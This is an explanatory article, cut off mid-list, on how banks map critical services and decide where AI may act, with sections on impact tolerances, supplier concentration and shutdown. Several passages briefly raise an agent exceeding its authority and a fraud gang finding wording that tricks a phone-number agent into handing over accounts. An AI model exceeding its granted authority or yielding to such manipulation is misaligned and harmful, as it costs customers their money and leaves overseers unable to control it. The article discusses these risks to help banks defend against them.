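# Where banks can let AI act in critical services, and where they need kill switches and manual control

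## Critical banking services and the decision about AI

A bank's critical services are those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the bank or the financial system. UK rules call these "important business services". Payments and account access are the clearest examples, because without them people cannot pay rent and firms cannot pay their suppliers, which soon causes problems for the suppliers too. Banks are now using AI in these services to screen payments for fraud, answer customers and assess loans. Each bank therefore has to decide what the AI may do at every step, and where the work can stop when something goes wrong.

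The two UK authorities that supervise banks, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, require a bank to name its critical services and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption that the bank has decided its customers and the market can bear, usually stated as a length of time. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a single-author preprint from Oxford, explains that these rules assume systems will fail, so the bank must show that it can stay within its tolerance under severe but plausible conditions.

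Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruption to payments from current accounts (all figures are illustrative). At nine on a Friday morning, its fraud-screening model stops responding, and no payment can leave until the model has scored it. The tolerance applies to the whole payment service, whichever component fails, so the 24 hours start at nine even though the payment system itself still works. If staff can switch to an older set of fixed rules by three that afternoon, the bank stays within its tolerance. If nobody kept those rules and the supplier needs until Monday to fix the model, the bank breaches its tolerance, and some customers go the weekend without money for food.

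### What an AI system can change

A scoring model takes in data about a case and returns a number, such as the estimated probability that a payment is fraudulent. The score has no effect until ordinary software applies a rule to it, such as "hold every payment that scores above 0.9" (an illustrative threshold). A generative model returns text, images or computer code, and its output also has no effect until a person acts on it or another program sends it out. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. For example, an agent asked to settle a complaint about a duplicate payment might look up the account, refund the customer and close the case.

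Agents are still not the most dangerous of the three in every setting. A scoring model that triggers automatic blocks can lock thousands of customers out of their accounts in a morning, while an agent that can only read records cannot. The main difference is that the bank cannot list all of an agent's possible effects in advance. A fraud score can only lead to a payment going through or being held, but an agent can combine its tools in an order that nobody listed, so the only firm limit is the set of tools and permissions the bank has given it. The same language model can draft letters in one department and act as an agent in another, and only its access needs to differ.

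That access is growing. The FCA said in October 2026 that AI agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### Four ways to assign a step

A critical service consists of several steps that carry different risks, so a bank has to decide about AI separately for each step. In payments, these steps include reading a customer's instruction, checking identity, screening for fraud and releasing the money. The bank has four options for each step.

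| Assignment | What happens at the step | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | The AI system produces or carries out the result, and no person sees it first | Sorting incoming payment queries by subject |
| AI acts within limits | The AI system acts inside conditions that the bank has set; anything outside them goes to a person or stops | Releasing a held payment under £200 to a payee the customer has paid before |
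| AI advises and a person decides | The AI system recommends, and nothing takes effect until a person acts | Recommending that the bank freeze an account |
| The bank keeps AI out | People or fixed rules do the step, with no AI output feeding it | Changing the limits that bind the AI systems themselves |

Most of the difficulty is in the second row, because a limit can be so wide that the AI system in effect acts alone, or so narrow that staff approve everything by hand. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, opposes the narrow extreme. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監调查*, the regulator says controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and firms need not have a person approve every output or action.

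Assigning a task to a person or an AI system does not settle where the process can be stopped. A member of staff may approve a large transfer that nobody can recall once it has gone, and the bank may want a delay after the approval because the person can be wrong too. An AI system that sorts queries on its own may need no separate stop if the next team will notice a misfiled query and send it back. If the bank has limited an agent carefully but can switch it off only by halting the whole payment service, the people in charge will hesitate to use the switch in an emergency.

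### Reliability of a system, continuity of a service

All of these decisions involve two questions, which Shelby puts as "Is the system fit to be relied upon?" and "Does the service survive when it is not?" The first is about reliability, meaning whether the AI system is accurate, fair, explainable and well documented. The EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework mostly address this question. The second is about the continuity of the service. The rules on impact tolerances address it, and they apply whether the lost component was a model or a database.

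One of Shelby's cases shows how an AI system can pass the test of reliability while the service it supports fails the test of continuity. A bank replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a machine-learning model. Suppose the model satisfies reviewers on every count: it catches more fraud than the rules did, raises fewer false alarms, treats customer groups evenly and is fully documented. The bank then scraps the old rules because it no longer uses them. The model works as well as before, but if it fails, the bank must now either let payments through unmonitored or block them.

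A decision about the old rules, made outside the model, caused that failure. A reviewer who examined only the model, however strictly, would have had no reason to find the cause. Maintaining a copy of the rules would fix the problem, but improving the model would not.

The reverse can also happen. Shelby describes a firm that uses a large-language-model assistant for customer service but still has enough trained contact-centre staff to take all the calls. If the assistant turned out to be mediocre, the firm could remove it and the service would continue. But if the firm later cut the contact centre because it was half idle, the service could no longer continue without the assistant, even though the AI system itself had not changed.

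However, the two questions are not fully independent. In Shelby's other example, a firm has begun lending to a new kind of customer. Its credit model still scores each application on time, but the scores are increasingly wrong. A tolerance measured in hours of outage would not count this silent failure as a breach, because the model never stopped running. Shelby proposes that the tolerance also cover correctness, with a level of error, set in advance, at which the bank treats the service as having failed.

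The cases are stylised, and Shelby reports no trial of the proposed method at a bank. Shelby also gives no count of firms to support the claim that the teams responsible for model risk and for resilience "rarely share a register". But the distinction has support outside the preprint. The FCA's observations of October 2026 treat governance and resilience separately, and under resilience they tell firms to stress-test AI systems, keep fallback options and know where they rely on a single model. Survey data from UK firms also offer some support. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Firms classed many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested exit plans. This is roughly what one would expect if firms had worked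 on reliability first.

### How far banks have gone

Surveys of AI in finance seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance with support from the UK Foreign Office, puts adoption of agentic AI at 52% of 352 financial firms. More than half of those adopters (29 of the 52 percentage points) were still running pilots. The sample included insurers and crypto firms as well as banks. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs and only 149 were traditional institutions, among which adoption was 45%. Firms volunteered between October 2025 and January 2026 and rated themselves, and more than a third had 50 employees or fewer. The 52% figure is therefore decent evidence that financial firms are trying agents out, but poor evidence about what a large bank lets an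 agent do to a payment.

The UK survey is more useful on that point because it asked about autonomy. The Bank of England and the FCA published the survey, their fourth, as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that it drew 196 respondents, of whom 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of the 196, 86% used AI. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out, and 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. By Lewis Silkin's count, which includes planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Of the four assignments, UK firms have overwhelmingly chosen the one in which AI advises and a person decides.

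However, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of all the systems that firms rated as highly material, so a policy change at a few of them would matter far more than the percentages of firms suggest.

The survey's predecessor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is now of historical interest only. It covered 118 firms, 75% of which used AI, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The rise from 75% to 86% should be treated with caution because both the respondents and the questions changed. The 2% figures for full autonomy in the two surveys don't show a flat trend, because the earlier one, reported in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, is a share of AI use cases and the new one is a share of firms.

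Banking leaders expect AI to do far more than it does now. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) adds that about a quarter expected the shift within two years, and that the software companies SAS and Microsoft commissioned the survey. Both companies sell AI products to banks and gain if banks believe that the change is coming and that they are unready for it. This interest also matters for a much-repeated figure on missing kill switches, which comes from the same survey. The two accounts differ in wording, as Gibson refers to risk and credit decisions "at scale", while Noto refers to AI making risk decisions on its own and does not mention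 credit or scale.

The 76% and the UK survey's "fewer than 10%" can both be true. A scoring model that declines a loan without human review makes an autonomous credit decision but is not an agent. The time horizons also differ, since a bank can expect something by 2031 that is not in its current plans. The 76% is not evidence that banks have already handed over such decisions. Of the same 300 leaders, 41% reported using agentic AI in any form.

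Reports on AI agents use different thresholds for autonomy, which makes their figures hard to compare. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The UK's figure is only 2%, but it measures "broad autonomy", a stricter threshold than "autonomy", which an agent could meet if it may reorder its own search queries. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026, and found that 30% of the institutions used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it. Their uses included retrieving data, drafting and software development, with some activity related to trading.

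Together, the surveys suggest that agents are common in financial firms, but that agents with real authority over customers' money were rare in the UK as of autumn 2026. The Bank of England took a similar view in the spring. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

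### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

In the United States, supervisors had by then started to question banks directly about AI, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report of 13 October. Khaleej Times published the report as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources said that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (which insures deposits) were putting written and verbal questions to large, mid-size and smaller banks. All three agencies declined to comment.

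The inquiries centred on agents in areas such as cyber defence. The agencies asked what limits a bank places on its AI systems, how it monitors and approves their actions, and whether it can trace and audit an agent's decisions. They also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an autonomous system down. According to the sources, the agencies were still gathering information and were not yet telling banks what to do. A bank should therefore treat the questions as a sign of what interests supervisors and should not cite them as rules.

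Still, the reported US questions correspond to the two decisions a bank has to make for each step. Those about limits, approval and human involvement concern how the bank has assigned the step, and the one about shutdown concerns where the process can stop. None of them covers how customers would make payments after the bank had switched the AI off. One of Reuters' sources said euro-area supervisors had gone a little further, asking banks to map their uses of AI and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled manner. The source added that significant gaps remained at some firms.

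## Mapping a service from end to end

A bank needs a dependency map to work out which customers would lose what if one of its AI systems stopped. The map records every step in a service and what each step depends on. A list of the bank's uses of AI, which euro-area supervisors were reportedly asking for, isn't enough to work this out.

The people drawing the map start from the outcome the customer needs and work back to the trigger, the event that starts the service. At each step they ask what must already have happened. For account access, the outcome is that a customer gets into their account and sees the right balance. Before the bank can show the balance, it has to fetch it from the ledger, the system that records what each customer holds. Before that, it has to confirm who is asking, and before that, the customer has to open the app or phone the bank.

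Working forwards from the trigger would give the same list if the process were tidy. But people who start there tend to follow the system they know best and stop where their own department's work ends, so they are likely to miss the steps between departments.

Next, the team lists the people, systems, data, premises and suppliers that each step needs. The team can check each entry by asking whether the step would still happen if that resource suddenly became unavailable. Entries need to be specific, because "IT support" is of little use in an emergency if only two people know how to restart the ledger. The table shows part of such a map for an invented bank.

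| Step, from the outcome back to the trigger | People and premises | Systems and data | Outside suppliers | AI step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sees or hears the balance | Call-centre staff and building, for telephone customers | App, telephone system | Telephone and mobile networks | No |
| Bank fetches the balance | Ledger team, data centre | Ledger, customer records | Cloud provider | No |
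| Bank confirms identity in the app | Fraud team, for locked accounts | Login history, device data | Firm A, which sells the login software | Yes, inside Firm A's software |
| Bank confirms identity by telephone | None; staff no longer have the screens for security questions | Stored voice samples | Firm B, which sells the voice-checking software | Yes, inside Firm B's software |
| Bank directs the call to the right team | Call-centre manager | Telephone system | Firm C, which sells the telephone software | Yes, but missing from the AI register |
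| Customer opens the app or dials | None | Customer's own phone | Telephone and mobile networks | No |

The last column takes the most investigation. AI systems that the bank built itself are easy to mark, because somebody had to approve them and enter them in a register. AI inside bought software is harder to find, because the supplier may have added it in an update to, for example, a login product the bank bought years ago. In the UK survey of autumn 2026, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For third-party systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

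AI that a team has added without telling anyone is harder still to find. In the invented bank, the call-centre manager switched on a feature in the telephone software that listens to the caller's first sentence and chooses a queue. Nobody entered it in the register because the bank hadn't bought a new product. The mapping team will find this feature only by sitting with the people who do the work and asking, at each step, what produced the result on the screen. Network logs can also help, because they may contain connections to AI suppliers that the bank has no record of using.

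### Why an inventory or a flowchart is not enough

An inventory of AI models lists each model with its owner, its purpose and perhaps the date of its last validation. A bank can use it to find the models due for review. But if a supplier withdraws a model, the bank can't tell from the inventory which services will stop, because the entries don't link models to the steps in a service that use them.

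A process flowchart shows the steps of a service in order, but not what each step depends on. A flowchart of account access would show the app and the telephone line as separate branches. A manager reading it would reasonably conclude that customers could use one if the other failed, even if both depended on the same system.

The AI inventory and the service map can stop matching because, as Shelby argues, separate teams manage models and services. An AI system can then pass all its reviews without anyone having identified which service it belongs to.

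Banks can easily fix this by giving each AI system one reference number and using it in both the map and the register. A system whose number appears only on the map has not been reviewed. If the number appears only in the register, either the system supports no critical service or the map is missing a step.

### What the rules require

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Rulebook requires UK banks to map their critical services. A firm must "identify and document the necessary people, processes, technology, facilities and information" behind each one, with effort proportionate to the firm's size and complexity. The PRA explains its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/21, first published in March 2021. The updated version, *Operational resilience* (2022), has a separate chapter on mapping.

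The FCA made parallel rules through its policy statement PS21/3, *Building operational resilience*. The rules, in chapter 15A of the systems and controls part of its handbook, require a firm to review its mapping after any material change and at least once a year. The firm must also work out where several services rely on the same asset and where it lacks a substitute, according to *Operational resilience* by the accountancy firm Mazars.

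According to Protiviti's *U.K. supervisory authorities, Basel Committee refine resilience expectations* (2022), firms had to complete enough mapping to identify their vulnerabilities by March 2022 and be able to stay consistently within their impact tolerances by March 2025. Neither authority wrote its mapping rules with AI in mind, but Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a critical service is a resource like any other, so the bank has to map it and include it in its tests. Because both deadlines have passed, a UK bank that puts an AI system into such a service today has no grace period.

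The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, approaches mapping through technology. Article 8 requires a financial firm to document the business functions that rely on information technology, the assets that support them and the links between those assets, and to review the record at least once a year. The firm must also identify every process that depends on an outside technology supplier, and Article 28 requires it to keep a register of its contracts with those suppliers. Shelby reads the Act as treating an AI system that supports a financial service as information technology, so these requirements would all apply to it.

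The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common international standards, issued principles for operational resilience in March 2021. Under one of them, a bank should map the internal and external connections that its critical operations need, in enough detail to find weak points and support testing. The principle applies to banks only to the extent that national authorities adopt it in their own rules or supervision.

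A record that a bank builds only to satisfy DORA could leave out the two people who know how to restart the ledger, or the building they work in. The UK rules explicitly cover both people and buildings, so a bank subject to both regimes would do better to build the full service map first and draw its DORA records from it.

### How steps combine

Once the bank has its list of steps, it can estimate how often the whole service works. Steps are in series if the service needs every one of them. The availability of a step is the share of time for which it works, and if the steps fail independently of one another, the availability of the service is the product of theirs:

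A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

Suppose a service has five steps, each available 99.9% of the time. The availability of the whole service is then A = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%. In a 30-day month (720 hours), each step is down for about 43 minutes, but the service is down for about 3.6 hours.

The bank now adds an AI step that is available 99.5% of the time. Availability falls to 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.990, and the monthly loss doubles to about 7.2 hours. If the bank also keeps a fallback that works nine times in ten when the AI step is down, the step and its fallback together are available 0.995 + (0.005 × 0.9) = 0.9995 of the time. The service then loses just under four hours a month, so the fallback recovers nearly all the time lost by adding the AI step. This calculation assumes that staff can switch to the fallback at once, which the bank can confirm only by testing it.

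It also assumes that the fallback fails for reasons unconnected with the AI step. If two-thirds of the AI step's 3.6 hours of monthly downtime instead came from a supplier on which the fallback also depends, both would be down for those 2.4 hours. In the remaining 1.2 hours, the fallback would work nine times in ten, adding about 0.1 hours when neither works. The AI step and its fallback would then be down together for about 2.5 hours a month.

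| Arrangement (illustrative) | Availability of the service | Loss in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 99.9% each | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| With an AI step at 99.5% and no fallback | 99.0% | 7.2 hours |
| With the AI step and an independent fallback | 99.45% | just under 4 hours |
| With the AI step and a fallback that shares its supplier | 99.15% | 6.1 hours |

Steps in series cause less total downtime when they fail together. If all five of the original steps ran in one data centre and failed only when it failed, their outages would coincide and the service would lose 43 minutes a month instead of 3.6 hours. But a fallback is useful only if it keeps working while the main system is down, so it doesn't help when the same cause disables both. A bank that multiplies availabilities without checking for shared causes will therefore tend to underestimate how reliable its chain of steps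 is and overestimate how much its fallbacks help.

A bank also cannot compare an average directly with its impact tolerance. A loss of 3.6 hours a month is about 43 hours a year. A dozen short outages adding up to 43 hours would not breach a 24-hour tolerance, but a single 43-hour outage would. The calculation leaves out silent failures too, because the step keeps running during them.

### Two ways into an account, one supplier

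The hypothetical bank's app and telephone line each give customers access 99% of the time. If they failed independently, both would be down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about four minutes a month. With so little downtime, the bank would see no reason to pay for a third channel.

The mapping team then asks Firm A and Firm B what their products run on. The login software sends details of each attempt to an AI model that estimates whether the person is the real customer, and the voice-checking software sends a recording of the caller to a different model. Both models belong to the same company, Supplier M. The bank has no contract with Supplier M and had never listed it anywhere.

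If Supplier M is out for 0.5% of the month, the app and the telephone line fail together for at least 3.6 hours, about fifty times the original estimate. The 99% figure for each channel was correct, but the bank was wrong to multiply the two failure rates, because Supplier M caused half of each channel's lost time.

Even if Supplier M improved its availability to 99.9%, customers would still lose both channels for about 43 minutes a month. The bank would gain more by giving call-centre staff their security-question screens back, because the telephone line could then work without Supplier M. Joint outages would fall back to a matter of minutes, provided nothing else connects the two channels. Fraudsters can often find the answers to security questions, so the bank might not want to use the old screens every day, but it could keep them ready for when Supplier M is down.

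The effort a shared dependency deserves depends on how critical it is and how easily the bank could replace it. The bank also needs to know both when it chooses which steps AI may carry out.

### When many banks use the same supplier

Supplier M may also sell to the bank's competitors, but the bank's own map can't show this. Outside suppliers are more common in the AI systems that matter most. Wraight reports that third-party systems made up 39% of all AI systems in the UK survey but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest suppliers of models through an API (a connection through which a bank's software calls a model running elsewhere) accounted for 54% of reported API relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of relationships in that category.

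These percentages count relationships, so they don't measure how much of a bank's work passes through each supplier. They may also understate the concentration, because a bank may use two model suppliers that both rent computers from the same cloud company.

A shared supplier creates a problem that no bank can solve by itself. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a 2024 paper by Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues at the Bank of England, explains that when many institutions rely on a common technology, one disruption can hit all of them at once, and the resilience of each firm may not be enough to protect the system. One of its examples is the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which followed a flawed update from the cyber-security company CrowdStrike.

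Fallback plans can fail for the same reason. Suppose ten banks use Supplier M, and each plans to move to Supplier N in an emergency. If Supplier N can take only two new banks at short notice, eight of the plans will fail, even if every one passed its test. Mondaq's *UNGA 81 And Financial Services* (2026) calls this "concurrency risk" and extends it to cloud capacity and specialist staff, which many firms would also need at the same time.

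Some evidence suggests that suppliers of critical functions are hard to replace. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites European Central Bank data in which 82% of the critical functions that banks had outsourced at the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to substitute. According to the same paper, EU authorities counted 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to a third party's failure. Both figures cover suppliers of every kind, so they reflect dependence on outside technology in general and don't measure reliance on AI specifically.

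### Oversight of critical third parties

UK law lets the authorities deal with suppliers directly. Since 2017, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored the risk of relying on a few suppliers, and in 2021 it concluded that this growing reliance could threaten financial stability without direct regulatory oversight of those suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). A 2023 Act created a regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury may designate a supplier as critical only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to DLA Piper's *New UK rules for critical third parties* (2024).

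Designating a supplier as a critical third party lets the Bank, the PRA and the FCA gather information from it, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, with effect from 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

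None of the nine mainly develops AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud and technology providers, and the oversight covers only the services it regards as systemic. A bank that rents a model from one of them shouldn't assume that regulators are overseeing that model.

The EU has a similar regime under DORA. It had designated 19 technology suppliers by July 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The EU authorities published those 19 names in November 2025. The list includes the large cloud companies but no specialist developer of AI models.

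Linklaters reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud suppliers before the end of 2026. That request has some support in the data, since three companies account for more than half of the reported relationships with model suppliers. But the legal test concerns the stability of the whole system, and in the spring the Bank of England did not yet see systemic risk in firms' use of generative or agentic AI. The government also expects the number of designations to stay small. The Bank is studying the issue, and Breeden told the committee that the AI Consortium, a group of public and private members, was working on concentration among model suppliers.

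Designating a supplier as a critical third party changes very little on the bank's map. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) confirms that firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for supplier failure. If Supplier M were designated, the invented bank would still have two channels that fail together.

### What a map misses

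Even a careful map starts to go out of date as soon as the team finishes it. Supplier M can replace the model behind its service overnight, and the bank's entry will still look right because the supplier and product names haven't changed. With yearly reviews, a wrong entry could remain for almost a year. UK firms seem weaker on this upkeep than on initial checks, since Lewis Silkin reports that approval and review before deployment were much more common in the survey than monitoring and periodic review afterwards.

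A bank can shorten the delay by holding back any change to a critical service until the owner of the affected step has updated the map. For changes on the supplier's side, it needs a contract that requires notice, and the survey lists model updates among the contract terms firms are now focusing on. Neither measure would have caught the call-centre manager's change to a setting, which involved no release or new contract, so someone still has to go back and watch the work.

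Suppliers' suppliers are harder to keep track of. The invented bank found Supplier M because Firm A and Firm B answered its question, but they might have refused, or not known which cloud company Supplier M depends on. In the UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. Regulators may soon be better placed than any bank to find shared suppliers, because UK firms will have to report more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters. If forty banks report the same supplier, a regulator can see a concentration that none of them could have found alone, although it will see only the suppliers that banks know to report.

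A map can describe every system correctly and still miss feedback between them. Suppose the app's login model starts refusing 4% of genuine customers on a day when 500,000 people try to log in (again, illustrative figures). That locks out 20,000 people. If half of them ring the bank, a call centre built for 6,000 calls a day receives 10,000 extra. Staff reset as many logins as they can, but the model treats a recent reset as a sign of fraud, so the next morning it refuses many of the same customers and they ring back.

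In this case no supplier has failed and the telephone line is technically available, but most of the people who need it can't get through. The map recorded that the app needs the login model, but not that the call centre's resets feed back into the model, or that the telephone line can replace the app only for as many people as its staff can answer. The mapping team can add both facts by asking whose workload or data each step's result changes, and by noting the capacity of each alternative.

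No single bank can map loops that run through other institutions. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the effect of agents on the financial system depends less on each AI model's capability than on how closely firms' systems are coupled and how much infrastructure they share. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a theoretical model. The paper's only data are on market reactions to news about what AI agents can do, so nobody can yet use it to estimate how often such loops occur or how much damage they cause.

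## Choosing which steps AI may carry out

A dependency map shows where a service uses AI and what stops when an AI step stops. Before giving an AI system authority over a step, the bank also has to consider what happens if the system keeps running and does the wrong thing. Seven questions cover both dangers:

1. How much harm would a wrong action do?
2. Can the bank undo it, and by when?
3. How many errors could occur before anyone notices?
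4. Can someone check the result without the AI?
5. Can the service run without the AI step?
6. Does the law require a person?
7. Would a person do better in the time available?

Suppose the invented bank from the last section sends login codes to the phone number on each customer's account, and is considering an agent to handle requests to change that number (all figures in this example are illustrative). The agent could refuse a genuine customer who has lost their phone, leaving them locked out until someone helps. It could also approve a fraudster's request, which would send the login codes to the fraudster and let them empty the account. The bank has to consider both errors because stricter checks against fraudsters will usually turn away more genuine customers.

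Staff can restore the old number in a minute, but they may not be able to recover money that has left the account. The bank therefore has to undo a wrong change before the fraudster's first payment, which might come ten minutes later. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. It treats drafts and recommendations as fully reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible. It also classifies changes to access permissions as irreversible, and treats them as amplifying risk.

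These classes are a good starting point, but they can be misleading. The scheme treats an update to a customer record as reversible, for example, but changing the phone number gives someone access to the account. The bank should classify an action by what it makes possible at later steps, which it can trace on its map.

The number of errors that build up unnoticed depends on three quantities:

errors before anyone notices ≈ requests per hour × share handled wrongly × hours until someone notices

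If the agent receives 20 requests an hour, handles 0.5% of them wrongly and runs for three days before the first complaint, it would hand over about seven accounts. But this assumes that the error rate stays the same. If a gang finds wording that the agent accepts 60% of the time and sends 500 requests overnight, the gang will have 300 accounts by morning. A cap of 150 changes a night would at least halve that, although genuine customers who asked after the agent reached the cap would have to wait. Delaying payments after each change would also give customers longer to notice before the money left.

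Staff could check a change without the AI by ringing the old number or asking for an identity document. A second AI model is a weaker check if it uses the same data or comes from the same supplier. Some decisions have no good check. A bank doesn't find out whether a borrower will repay until months after approving the loan, and it never finds out whether an applicant it declined would have repaid.

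Managers can switch the agent off at the first sign of trouble if call-centre staff can still change phone numbers. Otherwise, switching it off leaves every customer who has lost a phone without help, so managers will be tempted to keep it running while they investigate.

If the law requires a person to decide, the bank can't let AI act alone, however accurate it is. Often, though, the law only requires the bank to provide a person when the customer asks for one. The bank then needs enough staff to handle those requests, but not a person for every decision.

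Finally, the bank should compare the AI with its staff under the conditions they would actually work in. An employee with ten minutes and a way to call the old number may well catch a fraudster whom the agent would believe. With a minute per request and only the agent's recommendation to go on, the same employee has little chance of doing better than the agent.

### From the answers to an assignment

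The bank should first check whether the law rules out any of the four assignments. If the law leaves a choice, the bank should estimate the worst run of errors it could suffer, excluding errors it could undo in time. If customers and the bank could bear the harm from the remaining errors, AI may act alone.

If the worst case of letting AI carry out a step would be unbearable, the bank should look for a limit that would make it bearable, such as a cap on amounts, a restriction to certain customers or a delay. AI can then act within that limit. If no such limit exists, or if it would leave the AI with almost nothing to do, the AI should advise and a person should decide.

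That last option makes sense only if the person has the time and evidence to improve on the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, the bank should redesign the step or keep AI out of it. It should also keep AI out of any step that controls the AI itself.

| Step (illustrative) | What decides it | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a queue for a caller | A wrong queue costs the caller a few minutes, and the next team notices | AI acts alone |
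| Changing a phone number | A wrong change can empty an account, but confirmation from the old number and a nightly cap limit the damage | AI acts within limits; staff handle requests without confirmation |
| Closing an account on suspicion of fraud | The customer loses a basic service, and staff have days to gather evidence | AI advises and a person decides |
| Raising the agent's nightly cap | An error would weaken the limit on all the agent's other errors | The bank keeps AI out |

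Whether the service could run without the AI step mainly affects what the bank must have ready before it gives the AI any authority. It doesn't determine the answer in any of these rows.

### The Criticality-Substitutability Matrix

Shelby offers a method for working out how much preparation each AI step needs. The Criticality-Substitutability Matrix rates a step first by its criticality, meaning how much it contributes to a critical service and how badly its failure would eat into the impact tolerance. The second rating is for substitutability, which has three classes:

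- **Substitutable:** the bank could adopt another model or supplier "within acceptable effort and time".
- **Degradable:** the service could fall back on people, fixed rules or some other reduced process within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** the bank has no workable fallback, so losing the AI step means losing the service.

Shelby combines these classes with high or low criticality to produce four tiers.

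| Tier | Criticality and class | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, irreducible | Tell the board, seek assurance from the supplier, plan an exit and work to make the step replaceable |
| 2 | High, degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low, irreducible | Contain the step and watch for its spread into critical services |
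| 4 | Low, substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The bank had scrapped the old rules that its payment-monitoring model replaced, so that model belongs in Tier 1. The customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 because a full contact centre backs it up, and it would move towards Tier 1 if the bank cut the contact centre. The matrix is most useful when a step loses its fallback, because the bank then has to reconsider that step.

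The matrix works less well for the phone-number agent. Few customers change their number on any given day, and staff can do the job if the agent stops, so the step has low criticality and is degradable. Shelby's table has no tier for that combination. The nearest is Tier 4, which recommends light oversight, but the agent could let fraudsters take over hundreds of accounts in a night. The matrix doesn't capture this risk because it sorts steps mainly by what happens when the bank can't carry them out.

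Shelby addresses wrong outputs elsewhere in the framework, through the tolerance for correctness, and advises firms to contain autonomous systems so that their errors can't spread. The criticism therefore applies only to the matrix. A bank can use the matrix to decide which steps need a fallback, but shouldn't rely on it alone to decide how much an AI system may do.

The matrix is also qualitative, as Shelby acknowledges, so two teams could put the same step in different tiers. The "substitutable" class is especially loose because it is defined without reference to the impact tolerance. Suppose a bank could replace a supplier in six weeks and considers that acceptable. A highly critical step that relies on the supplier would then go into Tier 2, even though the service would breach a 24-hour tolerance long before the new supplier was ready. Shelby suggests a numerical score for the time and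 effort of substitution as future work. Until one exists, a bank could record how many hours each replacement would take and treat a step as irreducible if that time exceeds the tolerance and the step has no other fallback.

Rating steps one at a time can also hide how much a bank depends on a shared supplier, because each use of the supplier's model may have low criticality by itself. Shelby therefore adds a separate assessment of each supplier.

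### The OCC's framework for examiners

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) puts more weight on the harm that a wrong action could do. On 4 November 2026 it issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in normal business. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for the technologies previously known as artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026), so it can refer to a tool that drafts emails.

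The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars:

- **Purpose:** what the AI system may do.
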